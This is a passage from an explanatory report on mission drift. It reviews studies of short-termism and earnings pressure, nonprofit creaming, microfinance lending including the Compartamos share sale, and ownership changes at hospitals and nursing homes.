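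Asker and colleagues attribute the gap to short-termism by assuming that private firms with few owners face less short-term pressure but are otherwise comparable. The firms may not be comparable, because companies choose when to list, and many may do so after their fastest growth. Earnings are also a better guide to the future in mature industries, so the pattern across industries could partly reflect maturity. Another problem is that the study measured investment in fixed assets, which investors can see and which, in Stein's model, managers cut last.

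However, in 2016 Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found that listed natural gas producers in the United States responded more to new opportunities than private ones did. They attribute this to listed companies' easier access to capital. Being listed therefore brings pressure but also easier access to money, and the balance between the two may differ between industries.

Shai Bernstein found a better way to separate the effect of listing from the decision to list. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, published in 2015, compares companies that filed to go public and then listed with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls in the weeks after they file, and Bernstein used these market movements as a natural experiment. If one software firm files just before the Nasdaq rises and a similar firm files just before it falls, the first is more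 likely to end up listed, for reasons that have little to do with its research.

Companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents less often. By this measure, the quality of their own inventions fell by about 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms' technology, so they kept looking for new ideas but in different ways.

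The departures are evidence of selection, but they don't show that earnings pressure drove the inventors out. Going public makes early employees' shares easy to sell, and those who have just become rich may prefer to start their own companies. The same could happen at an organisation with a mission, where the early staff may care most about the mission.

### When executives can sell their shares

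Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen measured something close to Stein's π in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017). Companies often grant their chief executive shares that she can sell only after several years, when they "vest". *Equity Vesting and Investment* compares research and capital spending in quarters when many shares vested with spending in quarters when few did. The board had set the dates years earlier, so the timing is unlikely to depend on the company's investment opportunities in that quarter.

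Growth in research and capital spending slowed when more shares vested. In a 2013 draft, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of vesting shares was associated with a fall in research growth equal to 0.11% of total assets, more than a third of the average growth. Companies also issued more optimistic earnings guidance in the same quarters. A board could in principle time vesting for the end of a long project, when research spending would fall anyway, but this would not explain the optimistic guidance as easily.

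Of these designs, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a personal reward, because the executive and her company stay the same while her reason to care about today's share price changes. It also suggests making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares, a remedy that does not depend on anyone's character.

In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry estimated what such behaviour costs the economy. In his data, companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending and later produced less innovation, while managers who just missed them earned less. He built these facts into a model of economic growth, in which short-term pressure lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and welfare by about 1%. Over fifty years, that slower growth would leave the economy about 2.5% smaller. The estimate depends on the model,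 in which targets also do some good by restraining managers who would otherwise waste money.

### Earnings pressure and safety

Safety is closer to a humanitarian purpose than research is, because safety cuts can injure people who had no part in the decision. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied injury records that American workplaces had reported to the federal safety regulator. Rates of injury and illness were about 5 to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that met or just beat forecasts also gave their employees heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

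This is a correlation, but injuries were not most common at the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably, as they should have been if busy factories simply had more accidents and more profit. The link was also stronger where fewer workers belonged to unions and where injury claims had less effect on a company's insurance premiums. Managers apparently cut safety more readily when the people at risk had less power and accidents cost the company less. The people a charity serves often have little power too, and harm to them often costs the charity little.

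Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents, particularly at smaller carriers. This might seem to contradict Caskey and Ozel's study, in which companies that narrowly made enough money had more injuries.

The two results are compatible because Rose looked at how much an airline earned, while Caskey and Ozel looked at how close a company came to its forecast. Imagine a bus company that can save $2 million this year by putting off brake repairs. Analysts forecast a profit of $100 million. If the company is on course for $99 million, putting off the repairs lets it beat the forecast. If it is on course for $110 million, it can do the repairs and still beat the forecast. If it is on course for $60 million, it will miss the forecast either way, so it will probably do the repairs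 if it can afford them. But if it is on course for a loss and its bank is about to call in a loan, it may put off the repairs to stay in business.

A company may therefore cut safety because a target is just within reach or because it is short of money. The survey of finance executives shows signs of both. The imagined forecast alone made executives less likely to approve a good project, and 71% of unprofitable companies said they might delay one, compared with 51% of profitable companies. Peter Madsen's airline study fits the first reason, since accident risk peaked very close to the financial target.

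Higher profits remove the shortage of money, but a company may still be tempted to put off spending to meet a forecast. If the bus company's profits rise to $150 million and analysts raise their forecast to $151 million, it is again $1 million short and can again close the gap by putting off the repairs. More income can therefore protect an organisation's mission, while a demanding income target puts it at risk.

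### The dispute over short-termism

Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since at least the early 1980s. Sceptics of this charge, such as Steven Kaplan in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), argue that the damage should be obvious by now. Decades of neglecting the future should have hurt companies' profits, but profits were close to record levels relative to the economy. Venture capital and private equity funds should also have been able to earn exceptional returns from the opportunities that listed companies were missing, and Kaplan saw little sign that they had.

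In *Missing the Target* (2022), law professor Mark Roe asks whether stock markets have harmed the whole economy. He argues that American research spending has risen, and that investment in buildings and machinery has also weakened in countries where stock markets matter less. Shareholders who receive cash from one company can invest it in another. Investors have also paid very high prices for technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

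Short holding periods don't prove the critics right either. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a trader who will sell next month gains if the share price rises today on news of a good ten-year project. Trading could still do harm if it made prices swing for reasons unrelated to the business. Investors might then demand a higher return, and fewer projects would be worth the cost.

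The economist Michael Jensen went further and saw shareholder pressure as healthy, because it stops managers from wasting money on projects that mainly suit themselves. A fall in investment after a listing could then be good news. Stein replies that outsiders cannot see everything a manager knows, so pressure will stop some good projects along with the bad ones. None of the investment comparisons above can fully separate cuts to wasteful projects from cuts to good ones.

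Jensen also pointed to evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, which seems to show that managers have no reason to cut it. In Stein's model, however, the price should rise even if managers are investing too little. If they accept only hidden projects that return 47%, any project they announce must be exceptional, and investors will welcome it. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites survey evidence from Poterba and Summers that companies demand higher returns from projects than their cost of capital implies. This fits Stein's account, though companies may also demand high returns because the staff who propose projects tend to be optimistic.

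Kaplan's point about profits is serious, but high profits could also come from weak competition. They could coexist with the harm that Terry estimates, because other companies learn from a firm's research. When the firm cuts that research, those companies bear much of the loss, and that part does not appear in the firm's own profits.

The case that managers cut spending when they are close to a target or about to sell shares is much stronger than the case that stock markets have made the whole economy short-sighted. The behaviour of individual organisations matters more for mission drift. If a listed company drops its safety research and investors put the money into a chip maker, the research has not been replaced, even if the economy as a whole may be no worse off because, as Roe argues, money moves to other companies.

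### The proposal to report twice a year

American policymakers are now considering whether less frequent reporting would help. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. Companies could still report every quarter, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a review by the law firm A&O Shearman dated 23 November, says the plan was still a proposal then and that final versions of the SEC's main proposals should follow in early 2027. Earlier in November, the American audit regulator proposed a change to make it easier for companies that switch to half-yearly reporting to raise capital, according to *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting* (Corso, 2026).

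FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, supports the proposal as a meaningful step against short-termism. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026), a research group, disagrees, arguing that any short-termism probably has several interacting causes that less frequent reporting may not address, and that investors would lose information. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, thinks the change could make short-termism worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of Wharton professors told the SEC it had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

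Evidence from earlier changes in reporting rules is mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that investment fell substantially at American companies that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that neither change had a clear effect on investment, and that fewer than 10% of the companies had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015.

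American companies may be just as slow to stop quarterly reporting. The law firm memo *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that many companies that choose half-yearly reports will keep releasing important figures every quarter, at least at first. They will do so partly to keep talking to investors, and partly because executives and other insiders can generally trade the company's shares only after it has published its latest results.

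## Large-sample studies of charities and microfinance lenders that earn commercial income

Unlike most listed companies, charities have humanitarian missions, so they offer a more direct test of whether money leads an organisation to neglect the people it serves. Few researchers have run that test on a large sample. Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner (2014), in *Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like*, reviewed 599 articles and books on nonprofits that sell services, hire business managers or adopt business methods. They called the evidence on mission drift among service providers inconclusive. Some studies found that commercial income did not harm the mission or helped it, while others found that organisations cut what they provided to the poor.

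The disagreement partly follows the choice of method. Researchers who found harm had mostly studied a few organisations closely, while those who found benefits also used large datasets. A close study can detect changes that no dataset records, such as a counsellor giving less time to her most difficult clients, but researchers may choose an organisation because something there has already gone wrong. Maier and colleagues also excluded articles that praised business methods without empirical evidence but had no such rule for critical articles, which, if anything, should have tilted their review toward finding harm.

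Newer studies, summarised in Meyer's *Breaking Good?* (2025), have produced results more favourable to business methods. In a survey of 521 Swiss nonprofits, those that planned strategically reported less mission drift, while those under pressure from outside bodies reported more, as resource dependence theory would predict. Among 593 nonprofits in Vienna, those with plans, audits and staff training reported doing more for their communities. In a study of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco between 2005 and 2015, however, strategic planning made insolvency less likely but also made organisations less responsive to local needs.

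Most of these results concern management rather than commercial income, though, since a charity can write a strategic plan without selling anything. Only a study of about 400 to 500 Flemish nonprofits measured management and commercial income separately. The share of income from sales was not clearly related to how much service, advocacy or community-building work the nonprofits did. Meyer, who co-wrote both the Flemish and the Viennese studies, concedes that most of the data in this field come from executives. Executives often chose the management methods being studied, and may well think better of the results than their staff do.

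### Which clients charities choose

In *More Easy to Serve Inc*, Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025) examined creaming, a kind of conduct drift in which a charity puts people who are easy to help ahead of people with more complex needs. A charity that does this may appear to get better results.

Job programmes in Britain and Germany show how payment can encourage mission drift through the multitask problem, where rewarding one task draws effort away from others. Governments there paid contractors for each unemployed person who found work. One manager told researchers that this led contractors to concentrate on the easiest clients and "park" the rest, which meant identifying the people they couldn't help and ignoring them. Some front-line staff had low basic pay and a bonus for every placement.

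Suykens and colleagues surveyed nonprofit leaders in Belgium, Sweden, Hawaii and Arizona in 2022 to see how common creaming is. The leaders rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that their organisation sometimes prioritises easy-to-reach people over those with more complex demands. Of the 751 who answered, about 20% agreed to some degree, 19% were neutral and the rest disagreed. The leaders also estimated what share of their organisation's income came from sales and investments, and how strongly it competed for money with other nonprofits, government agencies and businesses.

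Charities with more commercial income reported slightly more creaming. Each extra percentage point of income from commercial sources was associated with a score about 0.01 points higher on the scale, so a charity that earns 70% of its income commercially would score about half a point higher than one that earns 20%. Competition for money was more clearly associated with creaming. Charities facing the most competition the survey allowed for are predicted to score about 1.2 points higher than those facing the least. But charities may compete for grants and donations as well as customers, so this result is only partly evidence about commercial income.

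Contrary to expectations, charities that felt the government treated them as contractors or monitored their output reported no more creaming than others. Suykens and colleagues suspect that the terms of a contract matter more than having one, which would fit the evidence from the job programmes. Charities that used more management tools reported slightly less creaming, in line with the studies in Meyer's review.

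These results are weak evidence of drift. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether a charity that picks easier clients today used to serve harder cases. The causation could also run the other way, because a charity with easy clients may find it easier to sell its services. The same person described both the pressure and the behaviour, so a pessimistic director might report a lot of both. Together, the measured factors explained only 11% of the variation in the answers.

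The question also means different things to different organisations. A homeless shelter that serves whoever is easiest to reach may have abandoned its purpose, but a sports club that does so has let nobody down. Only 177 of the 935 organisations in the analysis mainly provided social services, and they reported less creaming than the others. Suykens and colleagues call their findings a "universal warning", but their main regressions estimate one average association across all three countries. These regressions adjust for differences between countries and sectors but don't test whether the association holds in each.

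### Whether commercial income drives donors away

Donors could limit drift if they stopped giving to charities that became too commercial. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, tested part of this idea with a meta-analysis of 298 estimates from 25 studies. The average correlation between commercial income and donations was −0.03, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in donations. Hung interprets it as a loss of three cents in donations per dollar of commercial income, but a correlation cannot be converted into dollars in this way.

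Perhaps surprisingly, studies of business unrelated to the mission, such as a museum renting out its car park, gave slightly more favourable results than studies of commercial income as a whole. Hung suggests that charities can spend this money freely, including on fundraising. The link between commercial income and donations was more negative in American studies than in others.

If donors object to commercial income, their objections seem too weak to restrain most charities. But the correlation doesn't show what donors think. Donations may also fall because a charity with good sales income stops asking for them, or hold up because donors never learn how the charity earns its money.

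Hung's other meta-analysis covered 42 studies of nonprofit "capacity", which includes financial health and programme delivery. The average correlation between capacity and commercial income was −0.003, in effect zero. This does not support the fear that commercial income strengthens a charity's finances at the expense of its programmes, but it is a poor test of mission drift. Most of the studies measured capacity by donations, and a charity could deliver more programmes while shifting them to people who can pay.

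### Loan size as a measure of drift

Microfinance lenders are easier to study because they report how much they lend and to how many people. Many began as charities and later became companies or banks. Poorer people usually borrow less, so researchers treat a lender's average loan size as a sign of how poor its borrowers are. If the average rises from $150 to $400, the lender may have moved to better-off customers.

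A lender that wants more profit has a reason to move to richer borrowers, who take larger loans. Suppose it costs $20 to arrange and collect a loan of any size, and the lender pays 8% for the money it lends and charges 30%. If every borrower repays after a year, a $100 loan earns a profit of $2 and a $1,000 loan earns $200. To make the same profit per dollar on the small loan, the lender would have to charge 48%. It can therefore raise profits by finding richer borrowers or by charging poor ones more, but average loan size can show only the first.

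A larger average can also be good news. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz pointed out in 2011 that lenders often start clients on small loans and offer larger ones as they repay. Lenders may also take on better-off clients in order to subsidise poor ones. In the following invented example, a lender starts with 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each, and its average loan doubles in every case:

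| What happens | Clients afterwards | Average loan |
|---|---|---|
| Half the clients prosper and borrow more | 500 at $100 and 500 at $300, all original clients | $200 |
| The lender adds better-off clients to subsidise the poor ones | 1,000 at $100 and 1,000 at $300 | $200 |
| The lender replaces half its poor clients with better-off ones | 500 at $100 and 500 at $300, half of them new | $200 |

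Only the lender in the bottom row has abandoned any clients. The size of new clients' first loans would help to identify the lender whose old clients had prospered, because its new clients would still start at $100. It would not distinguish subsidy from replacement, since both lenders take on new clients who borrow $300. To tell those two apart, a researcher would need to count the poor clients who remain. Comparing countries is harder still, because a lender in a region with few very poor people may make large loans without having drifted.

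### Profit and outreach across many lenders

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) compared 124 microfinance lenders in 49 countries. Relatively few made a profit, although many had high repayment rates. Lenders could profit while serving poor people, but there was a trade-off between profitability and serving the poorest. Very high charges did not guarantee higher profits.

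Among lenders that served individuals rather than groups, those that covered their costs tended to make smaller loans, which suggests poorer clients, and to lend more to women. Larger lenders tended to make larger loans and to lend less to women. Growth may therefore put the mission at more risk than breaking even does, though comparing large lenders with small ones cannot show that any lender changed as it grew.

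Data that follow lenders over time come closer to testing for drift. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used 11 years of data, from 379 lenders in 74 countries according to a summary of their study. They looked at average loan size and at whether lenders moved toward individual loans, urban customers and men. The average loan had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted toward individual loans or urban customers. This counts against the claim that microfinance as a whole was abandoning the poor.

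Even so, Mersland and Strøm found that when a lender's average profit rose, its average loan tended to rise, as did the other signs of drift. They used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of profit on loan size from the effect of loan size on profit. Higher costs were also associated with larger loans. The two findings are consistent if falling costs offset the effect of profit. In the example above, a lender that cut its cost per loan from $20 to $10 would earn $12 instead of $2 on a $100 loan, so it would have less reason to seek richer clients.

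In 2017, Bert D'Espallier and colleagues studied lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies, and found that their average loan size grew after the change. Comparing the same lenders before and after removes many of the differences between charities and companies. It does not fully separate the effect of having shareholders from the reasons for converting, because a lender may become a company in order to raise money for larger loans. The growth could also partly reflect existing clients moving on to bigger loans, as Armendáriz and Szafarz warned.

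*Banks and Microbanks* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2013) found that microfinance lenders made smaller loans and reached more women in countries where ordinary banks were more widespread. Banks presumably take the better-off customers and leave microfinance lenders to look for poorer ones. This seems to contradict the survey of charities, in which competition went with more creaming. But the lenders were competing for clients, while the charities were competing for money, often from people other than their clients. Competition for funding makes it harder for a charity to afford clients who are expensive to serve.

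Later work has not produced a single figure for the trade-off between financial performance and service to the poor. Patrick Reichert's 2018 meta-analysis of microfinance studies found that whether a trade-off appears depends on how researchers measure the two. This is a reason to distrust general claims that profit does or does not cause drift in microfinance, including those based only on average loan size.

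### The Compartamos share sale

The best-known dispute about profit in microfinance concerns Compartamos, a Mexican lender whose loans stayed small. It began in 1990 as a charity that lent mainly to poor women, set up a for-profit company in 2000, became a bank in 2006 and listed on the stock market in April 2007. Existing shareholders sold 30% of the bank for about $450 million, which valued the bank at around $1.5 billion. They had invested about $6 million in 2000.

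That June, CGAP, a microfinance research group based at the World Bank, published Richard Rosenberg's analysis of the sale. Compartamos was earning about 86% a year in interest on its loans, and borrowers paid close to 100% once tax was included. Nearly a quarter of the interest became profit. Tiny loans are so expensive to manage that the bank would have had to charge around 65% even without any profit, but profit added some 20 percentage points to what poor borrowers paid.

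The original charity, ACCION (an American nonprofit) and the World Bank's investment arm together owned about two-thirds of the shares before the sale. ACCION had invested $1 million and sold half its stake for about $135 million, money it could spend on microfinance elsewhere. Directors and managers owned about 24%, worth more than $350 million at the sale price, which gave them a very large personal interest in the bank's profits, whatever their motives.

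Muhammad Yunus was appalled, saying that microcredit had arisen to fight moneylenders and that Compartamos had become one. He thought a lender that exists to help poor people should pass its gains on to them through lower rates.

The bank's founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, replied that profit had allowed them to reach many more people. Compartamos had grown from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 at the end of 2006, largely by reinvesting its earnings. The founders also expected high profits to attract other lenders, whose competition would lower interest rates. A charity that charged less but depended on donations might have left most of those borrowers with a local moneylender or no loan.

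The need to fund growth is a better defence of Compartamos's earlier profits than of the share sale. Shareholders sold shares they already owned, so the sale gave the bank no new money to lend, although it may have encouraged investors to back other microfinance lenders. By then the bank could also borrow from commercial investors, which weakened the case for charging existing borrowers extra to pay for expansion. Rosenberg doubted that the bank had needed to keep its interest rates so high.

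Whether this was mission drift depends on what Compartamos is compared with. It had already charged high rates as a charity, so private shareholders cannot explain why the rates were high to begin with, though they might explain why rates stayed high once the bank had cheaper ways to grow. Compartamos had kept its poor customers, and the complaint was about how much it earned from them. Average loan size would not have revealed this problem, because in 2006 the bank's average loan was only about $450, very small for a country as rich as Mexico.

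A later experiment tested how the loans affected borrowers. When Compartamos expanded into part of the northern state of Sonora in 2009, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman arranged for it to offer loans only in randomly chosen areas. Interest was about 110% a year. Their 2015 paper reported modest benefits for some borrowers and little sign of harm, but no clear rise in household income. The results don't support the view that the bank was ruining its customers, at least on average. They also weaken the founders' defence, because reaching ten times as many borrowers serves the mission only to the extent that the loans make people better off.

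## Before-and-after studies of hospitals and nursing homes that change owner

Hospitals and nursing homes record whether the people they serve fell, caught an infection or died, while microfinance loan records rarely show whether a client's life improved. In the United States, nonprofits, for-profit companies and public bodies all provide the same kinds of care, and researchers know when a hospital passes from one to another. They can compare the hospital before and after the sale, and use hospitals that kept their owner to account for other changes in those years. Suppose deaths fall by 2 per 1,000 patients at hospitals that were sold and by 5 per 1,000 at similar hospitals that weren't. The sold hospitals then had 3 more deaths per 1,000 than the comparison would predict.

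Nonprofit hospitals, however, receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits, as Duggan (2000) notes in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*. Their income comes mainly from what they charge, so evidence from them is a better guide to nonprofits with large commercial incomes than to food banks.

### When poor patients became profitable

Duggan's study is the most direct test of whether nonprofit status changes how an organisation responds to money, although it doesn't rely on hospitals changing owner. In 1990 California changed what it paid hospitals for treating the poor, and Duggan compared how nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals reacted.

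Until then, hospitals generally lost money on poor patients. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, covered only about 80% of the cost of treating them, and most uninsured patients could not pay. Under the new programme, a hospital qualified for extra money if Medicaid and uninsured patients accounted for at least 25% of its costs. The following year it received between $240 and $1,052 extra for every day that a Medicaid patient spent there. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients counted toward the 25% but brought no daily payment, so hospitals had much more to gain from Medicaid patients.

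Duggan used the change to test three theories. If the non-distribution constraint weakens the profit motive, nonprofit hospitals should have responded less than for-profit ones. If nonprofit managers are more altruistic, their hospitals should have spent more of the new money on poor patients. If local governments would take whatever their hospitals earned, public hospitals should not have responded at all.

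He followed 397 hospitals before and after the programme began, comparing those near or above the threshold with those well below it. He also adjusted for a separate expansion of Medicaid, which would have raised the number of Medicaid patients anyway. Among hospitals near or above the threshold, for-profits took in about 540 more Medicaid patients a year than the comparison would predict, and nonprofits about 700 more. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Public hospitals showed no increase.

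The table shows what share of California's Medicaid and uninsured hospital patients each type treated:

| | Medicaid, 1990 | Medicaid, 1995 | Uninsured, 1990 | Uninsured, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| For-profit | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Public | 42.5% | 29.3% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Both nonprofit and for-profit private hospitals took a larger share of the poor patients who had become profitable to treat and a smaller share of those who had not. Some charities admit in surveys to similar selection, known as creaming, but the evidence here comes from patient records.

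The nonprofit hospitals also used the money much as the for-profit ones did. Their net worth rose by about $85 for every $100 they received, compared with $100 at for-profit hospitals, a difference that could again be due to chance. Nearly all of it went into financial assets, and neither group spent noticeably more on care, buildings or equipment. Local governments cut their subsidies to public hospitals by about $104 for every $100 the programme paid. Infant deaths fell across California, but no faster in the areas where the most Medicaid births had moved to private hospitals.

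Duggan concludes that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit hospitals. The admissions alone don't show that, because California wanted hospitals to treat more Medicaid patients. The unspent money is stronger evidence, though the data end in 1995 and a cautious nonprofit might have been saving in case the programme ended. The margin of error also allows for a nonprofit response about a fifth weaker than that of for-profit hospitals. Nonprofits had more beds on average (227 against 135), so their response may have been weaker in proportion to their size. But if nonprofit status greatly reduced the appeal of money, the effect should have been visible here.

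### Services that lose money

Nonprofit hospitals look more distinctive in the services they offer. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz (2005) studied more than 30 services at American urban hospitals between 1988 and 2000. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, and nonprofits were often in between. For-profit hospitals also responded more than the other two types when a service's profitability changed. Horwitz considered whether nonprofits found it harder to raise capital, but concluded that the hospitals' different objectives explained the pattern better.

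Horwitz and Austin Nichols later found that these differences had persisted. For example, government hospitals were the most likely to offer emergency psychiatric care, followed by nonprofits and then for-profits, according to a summary in Healthcare Economist. The summary also reports that profitable heart services grew more at nonprofit and government hospitals than at for-profit ones, so nonprofits took money into account too.

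These studies compare different hospitals, and some of the gap may come from size or history. Nonprofits tend to be larger, which makes them more likely to offer any given service, and a psychiatric department may survive because somebody founded it fifty years ago. The decisions also differ in how visible they are. A hospital could earn California's payment by admitting more patients to existing wards, whereas its board would have to publicly defend closing a psychiatric emergency department. A nonprofit may therefore put its mission ahead of money mainly when the public can see the decision.

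In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan found that nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours responded significantly more to California's payments than other nonprofits did. Financial constraints did not explain the difference, which he attributes to stronger competition. The make-up of nonprofit boards also varied between areas in a way consistent with the difference. According to Healthcare Dive, Horwitz and Nichols found that nonprofit and government hospitals shifted toward profitable services as the for-profit presence in an area grew.

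Nonprofit status alone therefore looks like a weak protection against mission drift. It seems to help preserve some loss-making services, but it did not noticeably reduce hospitals' response to a large payment, and hospitals with the same legal form behaved differently depending on their competitors. A nonprofit still controls the restructured OpenAI, and this evidence suggests that who sits on its board and how much competition OpenAI faces will matter more than its nonprofit status.

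### Hospitals that change hands

Conversions show what happens when an organisation gives up its nonprofit status. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025), a study of hospitals' for-profit orientation, describes two outcomes people expect. A converted hospital may cut unprofitable services that its community values, or it may become efficient enough to improve both its finances and its services.

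A 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found little sign of harm when hospitals became for-profit. It compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not (Healio, *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes*, 2014). Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others. Death rates, the quality of routine care and the shares of patients who were poor, disabled or from minorities did not change meaningfully (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that profit status was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

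This result covers only part of a hospital's mission. The data came from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, so the government paid the bills of the "poor" patients in the study. Joynt and colleagues had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a fall in it. The converted hospitals also had weaker finances than the others before the sale. Some might have cut care or closed if nobody had bought them, so steady quality could be better than what would have happened without a sale.

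Sales of public hospitals had worse results. In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 American public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. The new operators ran modest surpluses, partly by taking fewer Medicaid patients. They also employed 30% fewer physicians, though nursing staff levels did not change, according to Stanford's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*. Death rates rose among patients over 65 and, especially in low-income areas, among those aged 55 to 64.

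Duggan and colleagues estimate that, by the end of the period, the sales were causing about 920 extra deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million a year. That is three to four deaths a year per hospital, and about $750,000 saved per death. Evidence from other countries is similar. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Benjamin Goodair and colleagues reviewed 13 studies from a range of high-income countries and concluded that public hospitals typically deliver worse care after privatisation.

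Duggan's Californian results suggest one reason why privatising a public hospital might do more harm than converting a nonprofit to a for-profit. The nonprofits there already responded to financial incentives much as companies did, so becoming a company would change their behaviour little. The public hospitals had not responded at all, so a private operator, even a nonprofit one, would introduce a financial motive they had lacked.

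Conversion to for-profit status does seem to matter in nursing homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a review, cites studies from the United States and Sweden in which some measures of quality declined after homes became for-profit. Homes that changed in the other direction generally improved, but they had begun to improve before they converted, so something else must have contributed, such as better managers or a richer neighbourhood. Similar hidden differences could explain part of the decline at homes that became for-profit.

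### Private equity buyers

A private equity firm buys companies with its investors' money and a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit within a few years. Such firms owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Many of the homes they bought were already for-profit, so these purchases are better evidence about the effects of a stronger or more hurried profit motive than about the effects of losing charitable status.

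*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, by Gupta, Howell and colleagues, uses Medicare records to study patients in these homes. According to Tradeoffs, in *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners and separate its effect from that of joining a chain. Homes took lower-risk patients under private equity ownership, so a simple comparison of deaths would have been misleading. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which home a patient enters but has no other link to her chance of dying. Researchers often use the distance from a patient's house to the nearest home of each kind.

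With this adjustment, private equity ownership raised deaths by 11%. For every 100 patients who would have died in other homes, 111 would die in homes owned by private equity. Nurse staffing, patients' well-being and compliance with care standards declined. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home the instrument could affect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients.

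In hospitals, the evidence of harm is clearer for complications than for deaths. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 that were not, matched by type of owner, size, region and whether they taught medical students. The study followed Medicare patients for up to three years before and after each purchase.

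Falls, infections and other harms to patients in hospital rose by 25% relative to the comparison hospitals, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays. This is roughly one extra case a year among each hospital's Medicare patients. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 38%, even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Infections after surgery doubled at the purchased hospitals, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, there were too few operations to rule out chance.

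Deaths in hospital fell slightly, by 0.2 percentage points from a rate of 3.5%. The purchased hospitals were also treating slightly younger patients, fewer of them poor, and sending more patients to other hospitals, so the fall may not reflect better care. Thirty days after discharge, there was no clear difference in deaths. Kannan and colleagues suspect that staff cuts explain the increase in complications, since earlier studies had found such cuts after private equity purchases, but they did not measure staffing. They also caution that the firms may have chosen hospitals for reasons the data don't show, so the purchases may not have caused all of the increase.

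### Why the results differ

The buyer's debt and time horizon are one likely reason. Kannan and colleagues explain that a purchased hospital usually takes on the debt that paid for it, and that its new owner often sells within three to seven years. In nursing homes, interest payments rose by about 325% after a buyout and lease payments by 75%, while cash reserves fell by 38%, according to the campaign group Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which cites a 2021 draft by Gupta and colleagues.

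Suppose a nursing home company earns $5 million a year before interest, and its buyer makes it borrow $40 million at 8%. It now owes $3.2 million a year in interest, so it has to cut spending in a bad year that it could once have absorbed. The buyer plans to sell after five years for eight times annual earnings. Cutting $500,000 a year from nursing saves $2.5 million before the sale and adds $4 million to the sale price, provided the next owner doesn't notice that care has got worse. An owner who planned to keep the homes would have to weigh the savings against the patients the homes would eventually lose. This is Stein's argument about managers who are about to sell their shares, applied to a whole company. Debt and a short horizon usually arrive together, though, so it is hard to tell from the studies which one causes the harm.

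Competition between local hospitals can protect patients whom one hospital turns away, but it can also make nonprofits more commercial. After privatisation, the total number of Medicaid patients receiving hospital care fell only in areas with few competing hospitals, according to an earlier version of the study by Duggan and colleagues. Where there were more hospitals, poor patients could apparently go elsewhere. But nonprofits with many for-profit competitors behaved most like companies.

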